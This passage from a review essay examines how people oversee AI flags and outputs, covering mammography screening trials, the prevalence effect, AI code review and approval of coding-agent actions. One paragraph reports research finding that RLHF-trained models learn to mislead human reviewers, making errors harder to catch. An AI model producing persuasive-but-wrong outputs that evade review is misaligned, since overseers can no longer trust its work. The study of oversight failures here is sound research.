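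The alerts added little reading time overall. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms that triggered one, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms without a tag or an alert. At roughly 70 extra seconds each, 2,233 alerts would add 43 hours, or about 0.6 seconds for each woman in the AI group.

Radiologists, by contrast, could see the "normal" tags before reading. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that these tags may even use automation bias to discourage unnecessary recalls. The raw counts do not support this. Among mammograms that the AI rated normal, radiologists recalled more women in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000) than in the control group (10.8 per 1,000).

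The same counts may reflect omission errors. Among mammograms that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The gap is only about twice its standard error, and the comparison doesn't adjust for who read the mammograms. Even if the gap is real, the tags led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while the alerts led to 204 diagnoses.

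Overall, the adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. Before adjustment, the detection gap was only 6.4 against 6.0, and recalls were higher in the AI group, at 44.5 against 38.4. The groups contained different kinds of case because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for mammograms tagged normal and then switched to other software. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to correct for this, and several checks supported their method, but weighting gives weaker evidence than random assignment.

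Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls to 32.6 per 1,000, while the detection rate would have stayed at about 6.7 per 1,000. The 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag would have been missed.

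### The machine as a second reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI judged the same mammograms. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and a high AI score sent a mammogram to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The radiologist and the AI also recalled 4% fewer women.

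Independent reading loses its advantage if the people who settle disagreements discount the AI's opinion. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes an analysis of a trial with nearly 55,000 women in which radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human's opinion than the AI's. A consensus conference can therefore still miss a cancer that only the AI flagged.

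The result also changes if one person gives the final verdict after the AI instead of settling only the disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists who read after an AI with radiologists who read after a colleague:

| | Sensitivity of first reader | Sensitivity of final verdict | Specificity of first reader | Specificity of final verdict |
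|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads first | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist reads first | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

When radiologists read after an AI, they removed many false alarms but added few cancers, whereas after a colleague they added cancers but did not reduce false alarms on balance. Part of this difference may come from the AI's low specificity, which left more false alarms to remove. Like the radiologists reading after an AI, the programmers who worked with CriticGPT mostly filtered its comments and seldom added their own.

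Simulations suggest that replacing one reader with AI saves less time than the drop in readings implies. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* found about 50% fewer readings, even after counting disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's system on British mammograms, estimated a 32% cut in reading time and a 17.7% rise in detection. The time saving could be smaller partly because disagreements involve harder cases, which take longer to read. It also matters which reader the AI replaces. In the first simulation's screening programme, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate, so the researchers expected to find fewer cancers if AI replaced them.

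Adding the machine after two people have read everything saves no time, but it can find cancers that both missed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) tested this in live screening and found that it could detect an additional 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women. All of this evidence on machines as second readers comes from images.

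### One human reader or two

MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial described earlier, is the strongest test of sorting. An AI scored each mammogram and sent those with high scores to two radiologists and the rest to one. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had a single reader. If the other 10% had two, the average was 1.1 readings per woman, 45% fewer than the control group's 2. The trial measured a 44% saving, so fewer readings could account for essentially all of it, even if radiologists read no faster. They could even have spent somewhat longer on each mammogram and still finished sooner.

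The next table compares the results with those of PRAIM. The MASAI figures for recalls come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37 | 38 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 28.3% | 24.8% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
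| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | not yet known | not yet known |

Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, after a woman has been told her mammogram is clear. They are the best available evidence of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the final rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% range 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the trial met its goal, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

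This affects how to read the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity in the trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 surfaced afterwards. If radiologists had found only those 0.2 extra cancers at screening, sensitivity would have reached about 77%.

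Most of the gain therefore consists of cancers that would otherwise not have been diagnosed before the next round. Finding them earlier may save lives, or it may lead to unnecessary treatment for some women. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, and that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89).

The MASAI trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the AI's help during the read. In the running example, assigning two readers to flagged items and one to the rest, without showing anyone the flags, produced lower specificity than assigning two readers to every item. In MASAI, specificity was equal and sensitivity was higher, which suggests that the help during the read contributed. A British trial listed in the ISRCTN registry, *Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH)*, will compare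 two of the schedules directly. AI will replace the second reader in one group and sort the mammograms in another, while a control group will have two human readers.

The choice between one human reader and two has been tested only on images. For text, researchers have tested the choice between one reader and none. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the best results came from letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and giving people the rest. This depends on people judging the remaining statements well. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people were right on 28.4% of the items on which an AI had low confidence, while the AI was right on 37.7%, so handing those items to unaided people would have lowered accuracy. When people also saw the AI's top two answers, they reached 38.3%, mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than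 catching the AI's mistakes.

### Making people answer first, or wait

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of deliberately slowing people down, with 199 participants. People had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away.

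Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't, so they may be least helpful to the reviewers most inclined to accept whatever is on the screen. Requiring a first answer also takes time under a deadline, as the experiment with alien puzzles found.

Requiring reviewers to answer before they see the flag makes them form a judgement that the machine hasn't influenced, and gives the organisation a record of it. A forced wait only gives them time to think, which they may spend looking at something else.

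A minimum viewing time has the same weakness. If the software in the running example kept each of the 865 unflagged items on the screen for 20 seconds longer, the review would take 4.8 more hours. The over-reliant reviewer described earlier caught two of the ten targets that the machine missed, but would have caught seven unaided. The rule could therefore recover about five targets at best, and each would take nearly an hour of extra viewing time.

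Requiring a minimum viewing time may recover far fewer of the cancers the AI missed. The eye-tracking study of British mammogram readers could not rule out that they had looked at these cancers and dismissed them. If they had, more viewing time would not have helped much. A prompt to inspect the unflagged parts is more specific, but it would then fail for the same reason. Neither measure has evidence comparable to that from the screening trials.

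### Code reviews shown upfront or on request

Programmers have more freedom than radiologists to choose when they get help, because a chat assistant can review the whole code change immediately or wait for a question. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two real code changes, one with an assistant that began with a summary and a list of possible problems, and the other with an assistant that waited for a question. The researchers alternated which change came with which version.

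They designed the silent version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that reviewers who start from a machine's comments concentrate on the lines those comments mention. One participant had a similar worry about the upfront review, saying "I feel like maybe I could miss something else". Even so, participants generally preferred the upfront review, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code, though some preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code well.

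Aðalsteinsson and colleagues interviewed and observed participants but did not measure how many bugs they found or how long they took. Participants' preferences are a poor substitute for those measures, since people in Buçinca and colleagues' study disliked the designs that protected them best. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues were also in the room and sometimes helped participants rephrase their questions.

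The participants' reasons still suggest a conflict between saving time and reviewing independently. An upfront summary is most useful when a change is large and the reviewer doesn't know the code, but that is also when the reviewer is least able to notice what the summary left out. As a compromise, one participant proposed that the assistant explain what the code does, and that the reviewer then look for problems alone before asking the assistant whether there are any others. This resembles the German alerts, which appear after the radiologist has looked, but nobody has yet measured whether this approach helps programmers catch more bugs.

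## Do the laboratory results hold in routine review?

In many of the experiments described so far, about half the items contained a target, and the session lasted an hour or two. In routine screening, fewer than one item in a hundred may contain a target, the work continues for years, and most of the flags a reviewer checks may be false. A radiologist who misses a cancer may also harm a patient and face a lawsuit, while a participant who misses a false sentence in an experiment loses a few cents at most. High stakes might make reviewers more careful, but rare targets and repetition might make them less careful.

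### Rare targets are easier to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also took much less time to decide that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare. In a later experiment with X-rays of luggage, people missed 20% of targets when half the images contained one and 46% when 2% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

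Some targets appear in far fewer than 1% of searches. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so rarity may not be the only reason they missed them. Radiologists have the same disadvantage, since some signs of breast cancer appear in fewer than one mammogram in 2,000.

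Professional training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in newly qualified baggage screeners, as they report in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The screeners inspected five sets of bags, and weapons were common only in the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They detected weapons better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, although practice could account for some of it. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback may therefore help, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they also increased false alarms in earlier experiments.

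Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran the closest test of routine work, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case while reading it. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. The values of d′ and c in this table are calculated from the published rates.

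| | Routine work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in routine work, so those seven were visible. Evidently, neither the higher stakes of routine work nor the marks that the detection software of the time put on the mammograms prevented the misses. However, the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the laboratory could report a doubtful shadow without sending a healthy woman for more tests, which may also have lowered their threshold for reporting one.

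### Does rarity change the criterion or d′?

Both d′ and the criterion differ in that table, but the fall in d′ is uncertain. If only the criterion had moved, radiologists would have wrongly reported about 10% of the healthy mammograms in routine work instead of 20%, a difference of only five mammograms. Pooling the results of 14 radiologists also tends to lower d′.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Low prevalence raised the criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on d′ (0.13 standard deviations, 95% range −0.11 to 0.37). The prevalence effect is therefore mainly a change in criterion. The average shift may be exaggerated, because small studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed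 for the analysis.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Laboratory experiments often provide this feedback, but a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for months or years. The shift could therefore be smaller in routine work than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found no detectable difference between professionals and novices, or between tasks with and without a time limit. The time-limit result is weak evidence because the tasks with strict limits were often simpler in other ways.

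A higher criterion can also reflect a shorter search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Someone who stops early finds fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms, which results in a higher calculated criterion. A flag can help this person by pointing to an object they never looked at.

Reviewers can be right to become stricter when targets are rare. Suppose prevalence falls from 5% to 0.5% for the reviewer in the running example, while d′ stays at 1.81 and a miss is still 9.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The ideal criterion then rises from 0.38 to 1.67, at which the reviewer catches only 22% of the targets. Keeping the old criterion would be ideal only if a miss were about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A screening programme may well consider a missed cancer that bad, but its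 radiologists won't necessarily set their criteria accordingly.

### Most flags can be false even with an accurate machine

Rare targets also reduce the share of flags that are right. Suppose that 10,000 items include 50 targets, a prevalence of 0.5%, and that a machine has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 45 | 5 | 50 |
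| No target | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only about 8% of this machine's flags are correct, compared with 30% for the machine in the running example. The share is lower because targets are ten times rarer, even though a flag from this machine multiplies the odds of a target by 18 instead of 8. A reviewer who checks 100 items a day would see about five false flags a day, one true flag every two days or so, and one unflagged target every 20 working days.

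The prevalence assumed here is close to that in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

The flags also divide the items into two groups with very different prevalences. About 8% of the flagged items contain a target, but only about 0.05% of the others do. If the prevalence effect applies within each group, reviewers will be especially likely to miss the five targets that the machine missed. This could happen even if they don't trust the machine too much, because they almost never find a target among the unflagged items.

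Repeated false flags can also make people less willing to act on true ones, as Gadala and colleagues warned. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), a laboratory study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, compared an aid prone to false alarms with one prone to misses. False alarms hurt overall performance more, and made people respond less to the aid's alarms and rely on it less when it was silent. In the flag-volume example, a reviewer who dismissed half the flags without checking them would catch only about 22 of the 45 flagged targets, but would avoid many false alarms.

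Professionals do not always react this way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined collision alerts in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). Almost half of the alerts were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false ones, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers often acted before the alert because they could already see the conflict developing. Radiologists who overlook a faint shadow have less independent evidence, and over 90% of the flags in the example above are false.

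### Why older mammography software disappointed

Long before current AI systems, American clinics used software that marked suspicious regions on mammograms. In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Freer and Ulissey reported that radiologists at one centre read 12,860 mammograms, first without the marks and then with them. The radiologists found 41 cancers on the first reading and another eight after seeing the marks, a gain of 19.5%. The share of women they recalled for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

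Two much larger studies compared ordinary practice with and without such software. Fenton and colleagues, in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres introduced the software during the study, so their results could be compared before and after. Lehman and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 centres between 2003 and 2009. Both studies checked which women received a cancer diagnosis within a year.

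| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, before software | 80.4% | 90.2% | 4.15 |
| Fenton and colleagues, after software | 84.0% | 87.2% | 4.20 |
| Lehman and colleagues, without software | 87.3% | 91.4% | 4.1 |
| Lehman and colleagues, with software | 85.3% | 91.6% | 4.1 |

In the study by Fenton and colleagues, the fall in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance. Biopsies increased by about 20%. The rates in the table give a d′ of 2.15 before the software and 2.13 after it, and c falls from 0.22 to 0.07. On these figures, the software made radiologists more willing to report cancer without making them better at recognising it.

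The seven centres might have needed more time to get used to the software, or differed from the others in ways that affected the result. Lehman and colleagues covered a later period and far more readings with the software, and they still found no benefit. Among radiologists who worked both ways, the odds of detecting a cancer with the software were 0.53 times the odds without it. At that ratio, a radiologist who detected 87% of cancers without the software would detect about 78% with it. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.29 to 0.97. Radiologists may also have read different kinds of case with and without the software.

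Freer and Ulissey's design helps explain the contrast. Radiologists saw the marks only after an unaided read, so Freer and Ulissey could count the extra cancers found with the marks, but not any that radiologists missed because they relied on them. In ordinary practice, a busy radiologist might look at the marks first, or search less carefully because they expect to see them later. Flags can also look more useful in test sets with many cancers, because a larger share of the flags are correct.

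These studies tested older software that relied largely on image features specified by engineers. Their results are a poor guide to the accuracy of current AI, and MASAI and PRAIM found higher detection rates with modern systems. The older studies are still good evidence that a gain in a reader study can disappear when the same kind of help is used in routine practice.

### An AI reviewer in a software company

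Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the program. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects at Beko, a home appliance company. Beko had introduced an AI reviewer that used a version of GPT-4, and it commented on 1,568 of the pull requests.

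Programmers had to label what they did with each comment. Of 1,408 labelled comments, they marked 73.8% as resolved and 21.3% as "won't fix", the label for suggestions that were faulty or impossible to implement. These figures are only limited evidence that this AI produced far fewer false flags than the machine in the example above, because a comment can be valid without identifying a bug. Programmers may also have accepted unnecessary suggestions, or chosen "resolved" just to close the discussion.

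The average time to close a pull request increased from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The result differed between projects:

| | Time to close before AI | Time to close with AI | Human comments per pull request before AI | Human comments per pull request with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
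| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Part of the overall change in closing time may come from a different mix of projects, since Project 3 was much slower than the others and started using the AI later. In Project 2, people may have written fewer comments because programmers had already fixed the problems, or because they left the checking to the AI. One Beko employee feared reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". That would be an omission error, but Cihan and colleagues did not measure how many bugs reviewers missed.

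### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

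| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Human attention therefore became scarcer even though no item had a time limit. Reviewers who approved without comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong, but the study didn't record how thoroughly people read it.

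After June 2025, the company's pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to receive a human review, once the researchers accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change. The AI-labelled requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging or closing. The decline in human review affected AI-authored and other code alike.

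He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that review stayed accurate.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed changes contain a bug and reviewers catch 30 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. The other 20 get through, and programmers soon notice and revert five of them. Later, AI tools write better code, so only 30 of 1,000 changes contain a bug, but hurried reviewers catch just ten. Twenty bugs get through again and programmers revert five, so the revert rate is unchanged even though sensitivity has fallen to 33%.

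Programmers also fix many bugs with a new change instead of a revert, and may not notice others until long after the study ends. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, while total pull requests rose 1.8-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the added fixes addressed old or new bugs. They found no increase in bug fixes relative to new features in the two weeks after an author merged AI-written code, but they had no data on which files each change affected. A revert rate also provides almost no information about specificity, because sound changes that reviewers reject are not merged and so cannot be reverted.

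The company is an unusually strong supporter of AI, so other workplaces may differ. For open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people using AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in 332 active projects, human review was 3 to 12 percentage points less common for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap was no longer consistent after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

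When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company. More rounds could mean closer checking or worse code, so the number of rounds is no better than reverts as a measure of sensitivity.

### Approving what an agent does

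An AI agent that edits files and runs commands also needs checking while it works. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee such agents, and concluded that developers choose "efficient, not perfect, oversight". The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. But they found agent-written code hard to review and used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

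The experiment with silent defects showed how badly that shortcut can fail. The interviews show that experienced people use it outside the laboratory, but not how often it leads them to miss a bug. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were regular users of agents.

Many agents also ask for permission before taking certain actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests.

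Tired users would probably have a high approval rate, but so would careful users if most requests were harmless. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses nine of those and 61 harmless ones approves 93%. A user who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but stops fewer than one dangerous request on average. To tell these users apart, researchers would have to know which requests were dangerous. They could, for example, insert harmless test requests that look dangerous, much as Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms with known cancers.

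Users can also stop approving actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced individual approvals with general monitoring, but the figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

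### Unaided colonoscopy after months with AI

A single laboratory session can't show whether regular use of AI changes how well people work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI flags. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

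Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95% range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors may have lost some of their skill, or they may have become used to waiting for a flag and searched less actively when none could appear. Three months seems long enough for experienced doctors to form that habit, but short for them to lose a skill.

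The study was observational, so changes other than the introduction of AI may have affected detection. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 done with AI. If the doctors were busier, time pressure could have reduced detection even if AI had no effect on their skill. Patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

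Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate. If AI flags improve detection, as the randomised trials suggest, the lower rate could mean that adenomas had become rarer or harder to find for some other reason. It could equally mean that the doctors' own searching had deteriorated and the flags made up for only part of the loss. Comparing these results with those from centres that did not introduce AI during the same months would help to separate the two explanations.

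## Do the effects differ between images, text and code?

The effects may differ between images, text and code, but nobody has yet shown that the material itself makes the difference. An experiment on mammograms and one on code review also differ in their reviewers, the machine's accuracy, the time allowed and what counts as a correct detection. The Polish colonoscopy study had a similar problem, because more than one thing may have changed at once. Testing several materials in one experiment would help, but few researchers have done so.

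### Experiments that include more than one material

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested text and images using the same design. They recruited 225 online participants, about 25 for each combination of task and condition. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, or sorted satellite photographs or pictures of birds into ten classes. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and the rest saw the answer plus, on a third of the items, a warning about how often the AI was wrong on items of that kind. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 73% in every task.

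The AI's answer alone did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. With the warnings, the results differed:

| | Unaided accuracy | AI's accuracy | Accuracy with AI and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (text) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | no significant change |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People's own ability explains the results better than the type of material does, since the two image tasks had different results. On satellite images, people were far more accurate than the AI and had little to gain from it. On hotel reviews, they were barely better than chance, so the AI helped them, but they still did worse than the AI alone. People working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone only on bird images.

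The tasks also differed in the number of possible answers. A hotel review has only two possible verdicts, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but a person who rejects a wrong bird species must still choose among nine others.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's errors harder to spot. People reviewed text and code from models before and after this training, under time limits but without flags. The training barely improved the share of outputs that were correct. The researchers trained two versions of the text model, with different rewards.

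| | Answers about a long passage | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 35 freelancers | 10 students of computing or electronics |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Wrong verdicts before training | 41% and 43% | 31% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 48% and 59% | 46% |
| Fall in sensitivity | about 24 points | 18 points |

Training made errors harder to catch in both text answers and programs, by broadly similar amounts. Reviewers made fewer mistakes on programs, but those reviewing programs also had more time, relevant education and the option of running the code. The experiment therefore can't show that code is easier to review than text.

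### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results measured on different scales, the paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

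People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% range 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The results also varied with the type of data in the task:

| Data in the task | Number of results | Team compared with people alone | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 164 | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.03) | 0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) |
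| Text | 96 | 0.41 (0.22 to 0.60) | −0.17 (−0.47 to 0.13) |
| Numbers | 24 | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.06) | −1.08 (−1.28 to −0.89) |
| Several types | 78 | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.77) | −0.55 (−0.85 to −0.25) |
| Video | 8 | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.45) | −0.03 (−0.39 to 0.32) |

AI added about twice as much to people's performance on images as on text. If the two sets of experiments are independent, that gap of 0.43 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the last column, the gap between images and text is only about as large as its standard error.

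The gain may be larger on images because the AI was stronger there, not because of the material itself. Across all types of data, AI added 0.74 when it was better than people alone and 0.40 when people were better, a gap nearly as large as the one between images and text. Teams beat the AI alone by 0.69 on images and 0.63 on text. Subtracting these figures from the teams' gains over people alone gives rough support for this explanation, with the AI slightly ahead of people on images and slightly behind them on text. But g values with different standard deviations do not subtract exactly, and the 0.63 for text could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.26. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so their results can't show how much of the gap between images and text would remain if the AI had been equally strong on both.

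The analysis has no category for code. It combines many measures of performance without separating sensitivity from specificity, and it doesn't compare hurried with unhurried reviewers. It also includes tasks other than review, such as editing an AI-drafted summary. Experiments in which AI improved people's performance seem more likely to have been published, so all of the analysis's estimates of gains over people working alone may be too high.

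In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describe a system of AI agents that finds papers, extracts results and updates the meta-analysis. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI showed an average gain of 0.53 over people alone, but an average loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

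The type of data was again linked to the size of the gain (p = 0.003). This test shows that some types differ, but not whether images differ from text. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. The new analysis also covered only generative AI, which excludes the detection software used in most of the mammography studies, so it can't confirm the older gap between flagged images and text.

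### The main studies side by side

The next table compares the main studies of images, text and code. Changes are in percentage points, and empty cells mark limits and rates that the researchers did not report.

| Study and material | Reviewers | Time rule | Machine help | Machine's accuracy | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues: mammograms the AI got wrong | 10 screening readers | | Marks with scores | On the whole set, flagged 65% of cancers and 70% of healthy cases | −32 | +18 |
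| Rainey and colleagues: X-rays of arms and hands | Radiographers and students | | Heatmap, then verdict | Right on 12 of 21 | +16 (radiographers), −3 (students) | +1 (radiographers), +10 (students) |
| Lehman and colleagues: mammograms | 271 radiologists | Routine work | Marks from older software | | −2 | 0 |
| MASAI trial: mammograms | Radiologists | Routine work | Sorting and marks | | +7 | 0 |
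| Rice and colleagues: simulated drone task | Participants in a laboratory | Varied | Verdicts | High or low | | |
| Rosbach and colleagues: tissue images | 28 pathology experts | 10 seconds or no countdown | Estimated percentage | Accurate on about half | | |
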